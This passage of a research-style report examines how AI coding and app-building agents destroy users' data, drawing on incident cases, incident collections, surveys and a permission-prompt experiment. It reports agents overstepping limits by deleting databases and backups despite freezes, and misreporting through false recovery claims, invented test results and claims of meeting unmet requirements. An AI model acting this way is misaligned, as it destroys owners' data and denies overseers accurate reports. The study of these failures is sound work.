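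| Antigravity, test-phase app, 2026 | Unknown | The app's whole database | The user, after stopping a command | Re-entering data by hand |
| Google AI Studio, undated | Builds apps for clients, programming skill unclear | App files and a live database | The user | Older versions for the files; no reported recovery of the database |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Experienced programmer | Course platform, database and visible backups | Grigorev, when the site stopped loading | A hidden copy at AWS |
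| PocketOS, April 2026 | Founder of a software company | Production database and backups in the same volume | Crane's company, within minutes | Recovery by Railway |

The technical users' deletions affected more people and records than any of the others, which fits the argument that professionals have more to lose. They also made some of the same mistakes. Grigorev, like Tassos, let an agent run commands without asking for approval, and Crane, like Lemkin, relied on written rules that the agent could break.

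Skill did not decide whether the data came back, either. In the three best-documented database cases, another company held a usable copy, but the owner at first had reason to think there was none. Lemkin had only the agent's claim to go on, Grigorev saw no backups in the AWS console, and Crane went more than 30 hours without a clear answer from Railway. Where no such copy turned up, people used their own duplicates or typed the data in again.

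Skill was more useful in the hours between the deletion and the recovery. Grigorev found a log entry proving that a backup had existed, gave AWS the details and rebuilt the rest of his system while he waited. Crane knew which payment and calendar records could replace missing bookings. A shop owner might identify such records just as well, since that depends on knowing the business.

Getting someone's attention also helped. Lemkin and Crane posted to large audiences, and in each case the head of the company involved replied publicly. Grigorev could pay for faster support and got an answer in about 40 minutes. After a day, the Replit user with the paying customer was asking strangers on a forum for help. Access to help may matter as much as the ability to read code, and an unknown small business is likely to have less of it.

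One well-documented case is enough to establish that a failure can happen, so we know that an agent can ignore a freeze, that backups can disappear along with the database they protect, and that an owner can wrongly believe that data is gone. The causes are less certain where the only evidence is the agent's own explanation, as in several of the forum reports, and Lemkin's experience is a good reason not to treat such explanations as being as reliable as logs.

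Cases like these can't show whether non-programmers lose data more often than programmers, however many are collected. People post about dramatic losses and eloquent apologies from an agent, but they can't post about losses they haven't noticed. Similarly, a lack of famous cases on Lovable or Bolt would not show that those platforms are safer than Replit. Even sorting the known cases by skill is unreliable. Fortune called Lemkin an engineer, and TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* called Tassos a developer, although he had told The Register that he wasn't one. Comparing rates would also require knowing how many people in each group gave an agent access to live data and lost nothing.

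## Collections of incident reports: how common and how permanent the losses are

Several groups of researchers have gathered hundreds of public reports of agents causing harm. These collections can show what kinds of damage people report, how they discover it and whether they get their data back, but like the individual cases, they can't show how often agents destroy data. None of the five collections below systematically recorded whether the user could program, so they can't be used to compare programmers with non-programmers.

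### Where the reports come from

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were "issues" (bug reports and complaints) posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They read 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

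Five coding tools used mainly by programmers, including Claude Code and Cursor, account for 255 of the reports. Hosted app builders such as Replit account for at most the remaining 35. The study also concerns files on the user's own computer, not the databases behind live apps.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) drew the incidents in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* only from GitHub. They started with 16,586 issues from 13 projects. Three AI models picked out 789 that looked like safety failures, and human annotators confirmed 547.

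Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, examined fewer cases in more detail. Yan screened about a hundred of 1,161 GitHub issues about three coding agents and reconstructed 30 episodes in which the user had less control over the agent than expected. Yan deliberately chose well-documented cases and was the only person to classify them.

The other two collections cover many kinds of AI system besides coding agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including press reports, legal records and security advisories, and merged duplicates to reach 487 records. Most of these (285) are disclosures of a weakness or demonstrations of an attack rather than accidents, and only five of the 285 harmed anyone. The researchers declare that their employer sells agent-security products. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act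 on Our Behalf*, took 695 incidents from two public repositories that link to media reports. They define agents broadly enough to include companion chatbots and Tesla's driving software.

| Collection | Size | Figures closest to data loss | User's programming skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 290 reports, 158 with confirmed harm | Among incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% overwrote or altered files and 39% deleted them | Not recorded |
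| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 failures | 134 destructive operations; 170 failures with data loss, including lost code | Not recorded |
| Yan | 30 episodes | 3 with critical or irreversible damage | Not recorded case by case; "mostly experienced developers" |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records | No total; 87 failures without an attacker harmed someone | Not recorded |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents | No total; 42 incidents in which those affected had no effective remedy | Not recorded |

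The last two rows are the least related to this subject. The registry's 87 harmful failures include unwanted publications and accidents with self-driving machines. Some of the 42 incidents without a remedy involve chatbots that kept repeating false claims about a person. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the security company Cyera, counts 65 deletions, but coding agents caused most of those too.

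### How much of the damage was permanent

Only Zhong and colleagues give overall percentages for how often users could undo the damage. Among cases where the report showed this, 31% were easy to reverse and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from a backup. In the other 40%, the user could not fully undo the damage; the loss was total in 23% of cases and partial in 17%.

Some of the partial losses involved code that the user had not yet saved to Git, the version history tool most programmers use. Git can restore only code that someone has saved to it.

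The 40% is not the chance that a given loss will be permanent, because the percentages cover demonstrated attacks and leaked secrets as well as accidents, and nobody can take back a leaked password. People who recover their files within a minute also have little reason to write about it. Suppose 80 of 100 losses were recoverable and 20 were permanent. If one in ten people with a recoverable loss posted about it, and half of those with a permanent loss did, researchers would find 8 recoverable losses and 10 permanent ones. Permanent losses would then make up 56% of the reports but only 20% of all losses.

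Records of ordinary work suggest that complaints lean towards the worst cases. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 90.5% of the episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. Al Hasan and Biswas, who started from complaints, rated the severity of nearly 60% of the failures they collected as high or critical. The size of this gap means little, because the two studies used different scales and a session record can miss damage that appears later. But its direction is consistent with people mostly reporting serious trouble.

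The most severe rating also covers harm other than data loss. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 failures as critical, a category for immediate, irreversible harm. In one of their examples, a developer lost $2,400 because an agent set up a far larger database than the project needed.

Some reports were also written before the data was recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), dated three days after the deletion, describes "significant data loss". As *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) points out, a count made in the first few hours would have listed PocketOS and DataTalks.Club as permanent losses, although both later got their data back.

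The other collections do little to correct the estimate. Kumar and colleagues could not analyse reversibility because their sources contained too little information about it. Wang and colleagues report that neither of the repositories they used records whether the harm was reversible.

### How people found out

Zhong and colleagues found that 83% of users in reported incidents noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it later and about 8% never did, counting only the cases where they could tell. Users who never noticed typically missed the harm because an attacker had silently copied passwords or keys, and a security researcher reported it instead.

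These figures almost certainly make people look more observant than they are, because losses that nobody has noticed rarely reach the collection.

In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results or non-existent recovery steps. It acknowledged the harm and apologised in only 21%. A non-programmer who relied on the chat would not have learned of the harm in most of these cases.

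Yan's episodes show that experienced people also find out late. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began. People noticed during the action in 9 episodes and soon afterwards, before it had further effects, in 5. In the remaining 16, they noticed only after damage had occurred. When people stepped in, they fully contained the problem in 6 episodes and partly in 8.

In one of these episodes, an agent wrote an invisible character into a text file, and the damaged file went into the project's version history and backups. The user discovered the problem days later, only because Git stopped treating the file as text. Restoring the file from a backup brought the damage back. Someone without a programmer's tool like Git might never have noticed, or might have noticed so late that every retained copy contained the damage.

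### What users had approved

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes, and a report could have several. Problems with the user's review of the agent's actions were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but the approval prompt did not show what the action would do. Six reports involved both problems. Errors by the AI model were a factor in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software that runs the model and checks its actions were a factor in 218.

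Being able to read code would have made little difference in many of the 105. A user who has switched off approval prompts has nothing to review before the agent acts. Some prompts also omit the important information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever is in setup.py, which the prompt does not display. A programmer could open the file first, which would not help a non-programmer, but neither can judge the action from the prompt alone. The researchers then built a prototype file system that holds changes back until the user has seen their effects.

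Turning off a protection for one task can leave files unprotected during later ones. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In 17 of Yan's 30 episodes, a control worked as designed, but the user could not see what it covered. A control that the user had understood correctly failed in only 3. In another 5, the user treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it. One of these users told an agent to leave recent notes alone, show which old ones it had chosen and then delete them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup. A commenter pointed out that the instruction had no punctuation and could be misread, so the agent may have misunderstood it rather than ignored it.

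Yan argues that if experienced developers can't tell what a control covers, non-programmers may well find it harder, but calls this a hypothesis because all the evidence comes from coding agents. Non-programmers on a hosted platform may, however, have fewer settings to misunderstand, because the platform has already made most of the choices.

### Why the counts are not rates

The collections cannot show how common data loss is, because they record only some losses and do not give the total number of sessions, users or live databases.

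Al Hasan and Biswas say that they cannot estimate how likely any task is to fail. The 170 failures with data loss are about 1% of the 16,586 issues they started with, but this is a share of the issues people filed, many of which had nothing to do with safety. A tool that destroyed data for only a few of its millions of users could produce the same percentage as one that destroyed data every day.

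The number of failure labels that Al Hasan and Biswas assigned rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July and 182 in August, then fell to 99 in October. The lack of usage figures also makes it impossible to tell whether agents became more dangerous that summer or more people started using them.

Without the missing number, the incident reports cannot show whether automatic approval is dangerous. It appears in 80 of the 290 reports (28%) that Zhong and colleagues collected. Anthropic's figures, mentioned earlier, show that permission checks were switched off from the start in 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions. If the same were true of every tool, automatic approval would appear in about a quarter of the reports even if it had no effect on safety. But the two percentages come from different tools and periods, so they do not show that automatic approval is harmless either.

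Kumar and colleagues show how the mix of records in a collection can create a pattern. Among their records of generative AI systems that took some action, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants, which act least independently. They do not treat this difference as an effect of autonomy, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosed weaknesses or research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous systems.

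The registry also gives each event one record, however many people it affected, so a hobbyist's lost recipe collection and a company's lost customer database would count equally. Even if the registry listed every event, the number of records would be a poor measure of how much data each group had lost.

Which users appear in these collections depends on the sources. To file a GitHub issue, a user needs an account there and has to know that the tool has a page on the site. A shop owner whose app has lost its customer records is more likely to write to the platform's support team, where researchers can't see the message. Wang and colleagues used repositories that depend less on programmers, but they warn that these may over-represent severe outcomes and consumer products. The repositories are also far from complete, since only 6 of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title appeared in both.

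### How under-reporting could reverse the comparison

Even if a researcher knew that 10,000 programmers and 10,000 non-programmers had used agents on live data for a year, under-reporting could make the group with more losses look safer. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Programmers | Non-programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual losses | 100 | 200 |
| Losses the user notices | 90 | 140 |
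| Losses the user traces to the agent | 80 | 70 |
| Losses the user reports where researchers look | 40 | 10 |

Non-programmers lose data twice as often as programmers, but the researcher finds four times as many reports from programmers. The steepest proportional drop comes at the last step, when non-programmers report only 10 of the 70 losses they trace to the agent where researchers look, because in this example they rarely post on GitHub. Another 130 losses drop out earlier, because a person who can't inspect the database may not notice the loss, or may blame a slow connection or their own typing.

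The size of the distortion depends on each group's chance of reporting a loss:

Ratio in the reports = true ratio × (non-programmers' chance of reporting ÷ programmers' chance of reporting)

In the example, this is 2 × (5% ÷ 40%), or 0.25. If non-programmers reported 20% of their losses instead of 5%, each group would contribute 40 reports.

Under-reporting can also exaggerate a difference or create one. Suppose programmers and non-programmers each had 100 losses. Programmers might restore their data themselves and report only 10, while non-programmers who needed help reported 30. Non-programmers would then seem to have had three times as many losses. This error is more likely on a platform's help forum, where people go because they are stuck, and the opposite error is more likely on GitHub. Combining the two sources would not cancel the errors out unless someone knew how large each one was.

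More detailed incident reports would help explain why data losses happen, but they would not show how often. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting relies largely on public information and so misses evidence such as the agent's written reasoning. A coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed a framework for participating companies to disclose certain failures and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). To compare programmers with non-programmers, researchers would also need to know how many live databases each group had and how many lost no data during the year. The hosting platforms are best placed to find out, because they can count deletions and restores in their own logs, including those that users never report.

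## Surveys and observation: how people without programming training check and back up their apps

Researchers have to watch people build apps, or ask them about it, to learn whether they test the apps and keep a copy of the data. Platform logs could show how many databases were lost, but not whether the owners had taken either precaution. The studies described here are small and cover testing much more thoroughly than backups.

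### A teacher tests her own app

Cristina Mancas teaches children aged 6 to 11 in Bucharest and has no background in software development. Christian Mancas, a database academic, used to build the apps she needed. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how she instead used Google's app builder to make an app for managing school trips.

She wrote most of the specification, which was far more precise than the shop owner's one-line request. For example, it required each class to have 10 to 27 pupils and allowed only pupils in a class to join that class's trips. Christian Mancas added four technical requirements. One was referential integrity, a database rule that prevents a record from pointing to something that doesn't exist, as a payment for a deleted trip would. A non-programmer probably wouldn't know to ask for this rule.

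AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes, and the pair then spent more than 24 working hours testing it. She tested how the app behaved, while he examined the database design and the backup feature. The app looked good at first, with polished screens and demonstration data that included real Romanian schools, but many of its faults appeared only when the pair entered awkward data.

| What they tried | What the app did |
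|---|---|
| Typing a pupil's birth date instead of picking it from the calendar | Accepted any date, even one in the future |
| Correcting a birth date | Saved the new date but still showed the old age |
| Entering the same trip twice | Stored both copies |
| Changing the year of a trip | Accepted 2030, and also the year 1 |

The agent had reported that the app followed all the specified rules, including the one on birth dates. The specification did not mention unlikely trip dates or duplicate trips. The pair had deliberately left out the rule on duplicates to see whether the agent would add it.

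They report no lost records, and the app held only demonstration data. But an app that accepts any date lets a mistyped date overwrite a correct one without warning. The calendar on the same screen did block birth dates that were too early, so someone who tested only with the calendar would have concluded that the rule worked.

The pair planned to give the agent a full list of faults and test the corrected app in a later study. The case therefore shows that a teacher can find many faults by using an app, but not whether she could get them fixed without causing new ones. She was also better prepared than most beginners, because she was skilled with Microsoft Access databases and her co-author built a second app from the same specification for comparison. The testing took 24 hours, and few shop owners would spend that long on an app that took seven minutes to make.

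### What persuades owners to release an app

*AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) studied a larger group of 30 participants, who rated their programming experience at 1.5 out of 5 on average, although ten were students or professionals in computing. Each participant had agents build one app idea in two ways. In the simpler setup, one agent wrote the code and a separate evaluator checked it. The AppLooper setup added agents that posed as users, looked for technical faults and compared the app with the participant's requests.

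Before releasing an app, participants had to test each main function and mark it as passed or failed. People may test less when they aren't required to.

Participants judged 57 of the 60 apps ready for release, although the records show none that had met the system's own criteria for readiness. Under those criteria, a single minor issue could send an app back for revision, so the apps were not necessarily bad. More worryingly, participants said that 21 of the finished apps got stuck or broke at least once. They held back only three apps, so they judged at least 18 of those 21 ready. However, they reported these faults after making their decisions and may have noticed some of them too late.

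He and colleagues asked participants which app they trusted more at release. Sixteen chose the one from AppLooper, 3 chose the other and 11 had no clear preference. Some trusted an app more because other agents had checked it, and some because they had seen their own requests take effect. He and colleagues point out that neither reason involves reading code. Neither is good evidence that stored data is safe, since the shop's app gained a new phone box but lost its contact column.

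Ten participants said the agents' feedback in AppLooper made them less likely to try the app again themselves, compared with three in the simpler version. Leaving the testing to agents is reasonable if they test the right things. In one project, the agents checked that text was still there after the user left the app and came back, but that is a much easier test than checking whether years of records survive a change to the database.

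Participants did not always mind when an agent went beyond the request. Half of them said their AppLooper app was somewhat different from what they had first wanted, and 8 of those 15 still preferred it to the other app. One person liked the additions but also complained about buttons nobody had asked for. An owner can see and react to an extra button, but may never see an extra change to a table.

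The study was unlikely to reveal data loss because the researchers restricted access to real data and followed each app only up to the decision to release it. The sample was also small for detecting a rare event. Even if one app in 100 lost data during such a test, there would be a 55% chance that none of the 60 did, assuming independent losses. He and colleagues found no significant link between programming experience and trust, but a study of 30 people could easily miss a moderate one.

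Testing before the first release also misses faults introduced by later changes. In *FlowCheck* (2026), researchers had three AI systems, including Lovable, build four apps, add features, reorganise the code and then modify existing features. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system. The count does not measure how often data was lost, but the researchers' method would suit an app owner: they wrote down what the app should do before generating it, then checked it by hand after every stage. An owner who tries only the newest feature would not notice that an older one had stopped saving data.

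### Skipped tests and misplaced trust

People who write about their own projects online often describe doing much less. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) draws on 101 blog posts, articles and other informal sources, which contained 132 accounts of how people checked AI-generated code. People skipped testing and review in 36% of these accounts, tested or edited the code by hand in 29%, simply trusted it in 18%, and asked the AI to check its own work in 10%.

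These percentages are weak evidence of how common each habit is. They are shares of accounts, not of people, and one article could supply several accounts or describe somebody else's behaviour. The selection of sources is a bigger problem. Fawzy and colleagues were looking for vibe coding, so they searched for signs such as minimal testing and left out experienced developers who reviewed everything carefully. This selection was bound to include many people who skipped checks. Fawzy and colleagues warn against generalising from it to all vibe coders.

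The review is more useful as a list of habits that can hide data loss. A user who asks the agent to check its own work may get a confident but false answer, as Lemkin did when he asked about restoring his database. Users may also miss an empty column if they assume an app is correct because it runs without errors.

Experienced programmers sometimes skip reading the code too. In *Good Vibrations?*, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) analysed 134 posts on Reddit and LinkedIn and interviewed 11 people, only one of whom had never programmed before. One interviewee with 46 years of programming experience said that a vibe coder cares only whether the code behaves as expected, not what it looks like.

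### How much code developers read

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, including 13 students. Before running AI-generated code, 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line, 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. The most common check, used by 73.3%, was to run the code and look at the output, which requires no programming skill. Unit tests, small programs that each check one part of the code, were used by 26.7%.

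About half of developers with eight or more years' experience read every line, compared with only about 10% to 13% of those with up to seven years. Within the less experienced group, the share was roughly the same for developers in their first year and their fifth.

Nearly all respondents (99.1%) had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases. But both answers came from memory, and Latif and colleagues acknowledge that general conscientiousness could partly explain the link.

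People's accounts of their own checking can be unreliable, so the researchers also watched 14 developers at work. Two judged the app almost entirely by its screens and didn't read the code, much as a non-programmer would. Another doubted some code but accepted it because he had already paid for it and discarding it would waste the money. A non-programmer who buys credits from an app builder could easily reason the same way.

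*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* is more reassuring. Its researchers observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 between August and October 2025, all with at least three years' professional experience. Nine of the 13 used agents for work in a field they knew well, and they carefully reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. Two of these three refused to let the agent install extra software packages.

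The two studies may disagree partly because their participants differed. The 13 observed developers had a median of nine years' experience, and about half of the developers at that career stage in the Bangladeshi survey also read everything. People may also take more care when a researcher is watching.

### Reading code or knowing what to protect

If so many programmers don't read all the code, their advantage over non-programmers must partly come from something else. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) compares non-coders, novices and professional developers in a survey of 162 vibe coders. All three groups recognised that AI-generated code has weaknesses as well as strengths, but their ability to evaluate, debug and verify it depended on experience. General warnings that agents make mistakes may therefore do little for non-programmers, who seem to know this already but lack a way to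 act on it.

Some programming training does not remove the problem. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports a survey of 33 students who had built projects with agents. Most had already worked in software development, usually as interns. Only 36% believed they could assess whether the generated code was correct, while 58% believed they could notice when the agent departed from what they wanted. These answers measure confidence rather than skill, and they call for caution because earlier research found that spreadsheet builders were overconfident. If the students' answers are roughly right, people find it easier to supervise an agent's behaviour than to judge its code.

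Another study, *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026), used a platform built to hide the code from participants. Those who had done better in computer science were still more proficient, as were better writers. Their advantage cannot have come from reading the code. They may have described what they wanted more exactly or had a better idea of what could go wrong, although computer science achievement and writing skill could both reflect general ability. Skill at building an app also doesn't guarantee that its data will be protected.

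Developers use what they know to decide which work to keep away from the agent. Latif and colleagues observed several who designed the database or the login system themselves because mistakes there have serious consequences. One said he worked alone on "critical tasks like creating models or auth features". Models define how an app's data is structured, and auth features check who is logging in. Similarly, eight respondents in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* considered agents unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks, and none considered them suitable.

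The shop owner can't design a database by hand, so the agent has to do it. But an owner who knows that the customer table is irreplaceable and separate from the code can insist on a copy before any change to the table, even without being able to read code. In the school-trips project, the teacher knew which enrolments and payments the app had to record correctly, and her co-author knew that the database needed referential integrity and that someone should test the backup. A non-programmer working alone has the teacher's kind of knowledge but not the co-author's.

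On this evidence, knowing where the data is and what could destroy it probably protects an owner more than being able to read code, and it is easier to learn. This is a judgement about likely causes, because none of these studies measured how much data anyone lost.

### Copies of the code and copies of the data

The best-documented recovery habit among developers is version control, which means keeping a history of changes with a tool such as Git. Two of the 13 developers observed in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, and two who answered its survey, used it to make it easier to return to an earlier version. The survey did not specifically ask everyone about this, so many others may do the same.

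People who have version control don't always use it in time. Pimenova and colleagues quote a Reddit user who got so absorbed in vibe coding that 30 files had changed and hours of work were not yet in the version history.

Even a complete version history normally leaves out customers' records. AppLooper links each approval to an exact version of the code, so the owner knows which version they tested, but that version does not include the data users enter later. The study's two questionnaires covered trust, effort and many other topics, but not backups.

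The school-trips app had a backup button. It saved the database to the user's Downloads folder as a text file in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The app also advertised a copy in Microsoft Access format, but Mancas and Mancas could not obtain one. They list restoring a backup among the features they would like in future versions of AI Studio. The teacher could therefore save a copy of her data but had no simple way to load it back into the app.

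The app's File menu also had a button that reset the database to its demonstration data. Mancas and Mancas mention the button but do not report what it would do to real records. An owner should find out before entering a year's worth of trips, and export a copy of the data before trying the button.

A survey that asked only whether people back up their apps would count an owner with such a file as protected. It would also need to ask whether owners had ever restored a copy, which few people have reason to try until something is missing.

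## Experiments with approval prompts: what people outside software allow

An approval prompt can prevent data loss only if the owner refuses the right requests. The best evidence on how people outside software respond comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment that Ting Yan ran in August 2026. Yan preregistered the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The participants supervised a general assistant, not an app-building agent, but they had to decide whether it could permanently delete a record they had never asked it to touch.

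### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan recruited adults in the United States through an online testing service and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The analysis covers 113 people. Each followed an AI assistant through a scripted day of sorting email, travelling to the airport and wrapping up trip plans. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

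The experiment compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approving every action.** 34 people allowed or refused each of the 18 actions.
- **A model screens first.** For 44 people, an AI model let eight actions through and left the other ten for the person to decide. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

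People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with the screening model and about 40% for those with standing rules. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so blanket refusals don't explain the differences.

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and the screening model is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

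The share of people who approved each action when the assistant asked was as follows.

| Action nobody had requested | Approving every action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% (12 of 34) | 36% (16 of 44) | 59% (17 of 29) |
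| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Participants could understand these requests without reading code. They saw the words "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" above buttons to allow or deny the deletion. More than a third of those who had to approve every action still allowed it. Plain language alone therefore doesn't make people refuse, and if a platform merely translates its agent's commands, many users would probably approve deletions they never requested. Yan did not test the same actions in technical wording, so the experiment can't show how much the plain language helped.

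Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake. Nearly everyone allowed the call to the airport, probably because it seemed useful and harmless. The call accounts for 30 of the 96 approvals of overreach among people who were asked to approve each action. Excluding it, they allowed 32% of overreaching actions. Some participants may also have decided that losing an old timesheet didn't matter.

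A shop owner could reason like this about old customer records and be wrong, because past invoices might depend on them. The prompt in the experiment gave participants no information of that kind, including what was in the timesheet, whether another copy existed or why the assistant was trying to delete it.

Showing people fewer prompts did not make them refuse more. With the screening model, ten requests reached participants, and seven of those were overreach. Participants were also told that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure. They still blocked slightly less than those who answered all 18 prompts.

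### Why standing rules let more through

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Standing rules should protect people who know in advance that they don't want an agent to delete anything, but "ask" only postpones the decision. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically.

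Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. The day's tasks required the assistant to delete a promotional email and a duplicate itinerary, and a "never" rule for deletion would have blocked both. An app owner would face the same problem, since a useful agent has to delete test entries but keep customer records. For private information, though, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

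The 59% approval rate in this group comes from a selected set of people, because the assistant asked only the 29 who had chosen "ask" for deletions. The other six had already chosen "never" or "allow". If all six had chosen "never", 17 of the 35 timesheets (49%) would have been deleted. If all six had chosen "allow", 23 (66%) would have been deleted. Both figures are higher than the 35% among people who approved every action, so the selection doesn't explain the whole difference.

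Yan could not establish why people with standing rules approved more. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. They did not report feeling more in control than the other two groups. All three groups felt highly in control, however much overreach they let through, so an owner's confidence in a permission system is a poor measure of the protection it gives.

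People's stated preferences also poorly predicted what they would approve. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar situations, such as whether an assistant should delete an old record they hadn't asked it to touch. The standing-rules group later received prompts for 56 cases of overreach where they had answered "never", and they approved 24. Seventeen of the 35 people approved at least one of these. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons when they saw the details.

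Standing rules in a real product would also depend on software to recognise which actions count as deletion, whereas the experiment used categories that Yan had checked by hand. Yan built such software with an AI model that read each tool's description. In a test of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have.

### How far the results apply to app owners

Participants had nothing to lose, because the timesheet did not exist. A shop owner with real customers might read a deletion prompt more carefully, but would also be busy building something and eager to see it work, whereas these participants only had to supervise. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they had to approve every action, and the whole session took about 11 minutes.

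The experiment covered everyday tasks and included only one unrequested deletion. A timesheet is also easier to understand than a database table. When an agent asks to remove a table with an unfamiliar name, the owner may not know what data would be lost, even if the request is in plain language.

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for standing rules. Nineteen of the 35 people with standing rules came from this later batch, so they could have differed from the people assigned at random. The result is similar in the original random sample, where standing rules blocked 25 points less than approving every action, but only 16 people in that sample had standing rules.

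The study had no programmers for comparison, so it can't show whether people outside software approve more overreach than programmers would.

### What programmers do when an agent asks

Programmers describe themselves as careful with deletions. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. Most (69.2%) were less likely to allow file deletion than other actions, and 23.4% said they would never allow an agent to delete.

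One practitioner described in an interview how an agent requested permission to delete the C: drive, even though it was working in a confined environment. The practitioner asks agents to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand. Backups and Git provide further protection. An app owner can also ask for an explanation, but may be unable to do the deletion themselves.

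Of the practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee called careful reading "exhausting", and another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

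Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of action, including destructive or privileged commands. For each kind, between 21% and 36% of developers often approved it without close review. Developers who routinely looked at diffs of the agent's code were less likely to approve destructive commands this way. The survey can't show whether looking at diffs made them more careful, but a diff gives people something concrete to check. A non-programmer would need something equally concrete that doesn't require reading code.

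Behaviour in a test looked much worse than these self-reports. Anthropic's paid professional testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, 65% of the people outside software who were asked to approve each action refused the deletion. Going by these figures alone, the non-programmers were almost five times as likely to stop a destructive action.

That comparison is unfair to the testers. They were working on a coding task, and the dangerous command appeared once among routine prompts. Yan's participants knew their job was to supervise, and seven of their 18 decisions involved overreach, so they had frequent reminders to be suspicious. The prompts also differed in wording, and the actions differed in how obviously harmful they were.

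Even so, the two results make it hard to assume that programmers stop far more destructive actions than other people. In the earlier hypothetical example, the programmer stopped six attempts in ten and the non-programmer stopped two, but no experiment described here supports a gap that large. How often prompts appear and what else the person is trying to do may matter more than whether they can read the command.

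### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to prompts as they receive more of them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their knowledge of code presumably didn't change during the session, so it can't explain the drop.

Usage figures from real work are consistent with these experiments but easier to misread. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company later reported 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a user who received 1,000 prompts and refused only the 20 dangerous ones would still have approved 98%.

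Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans may be easier to disagree with because people have preferences about how to do a task as well as concerns about safety. But a non-programmer can also judge a plan if it describes what will happen to the data, and an owner may learn more from reading one plan before the work starts than from reading 50 separate commands.

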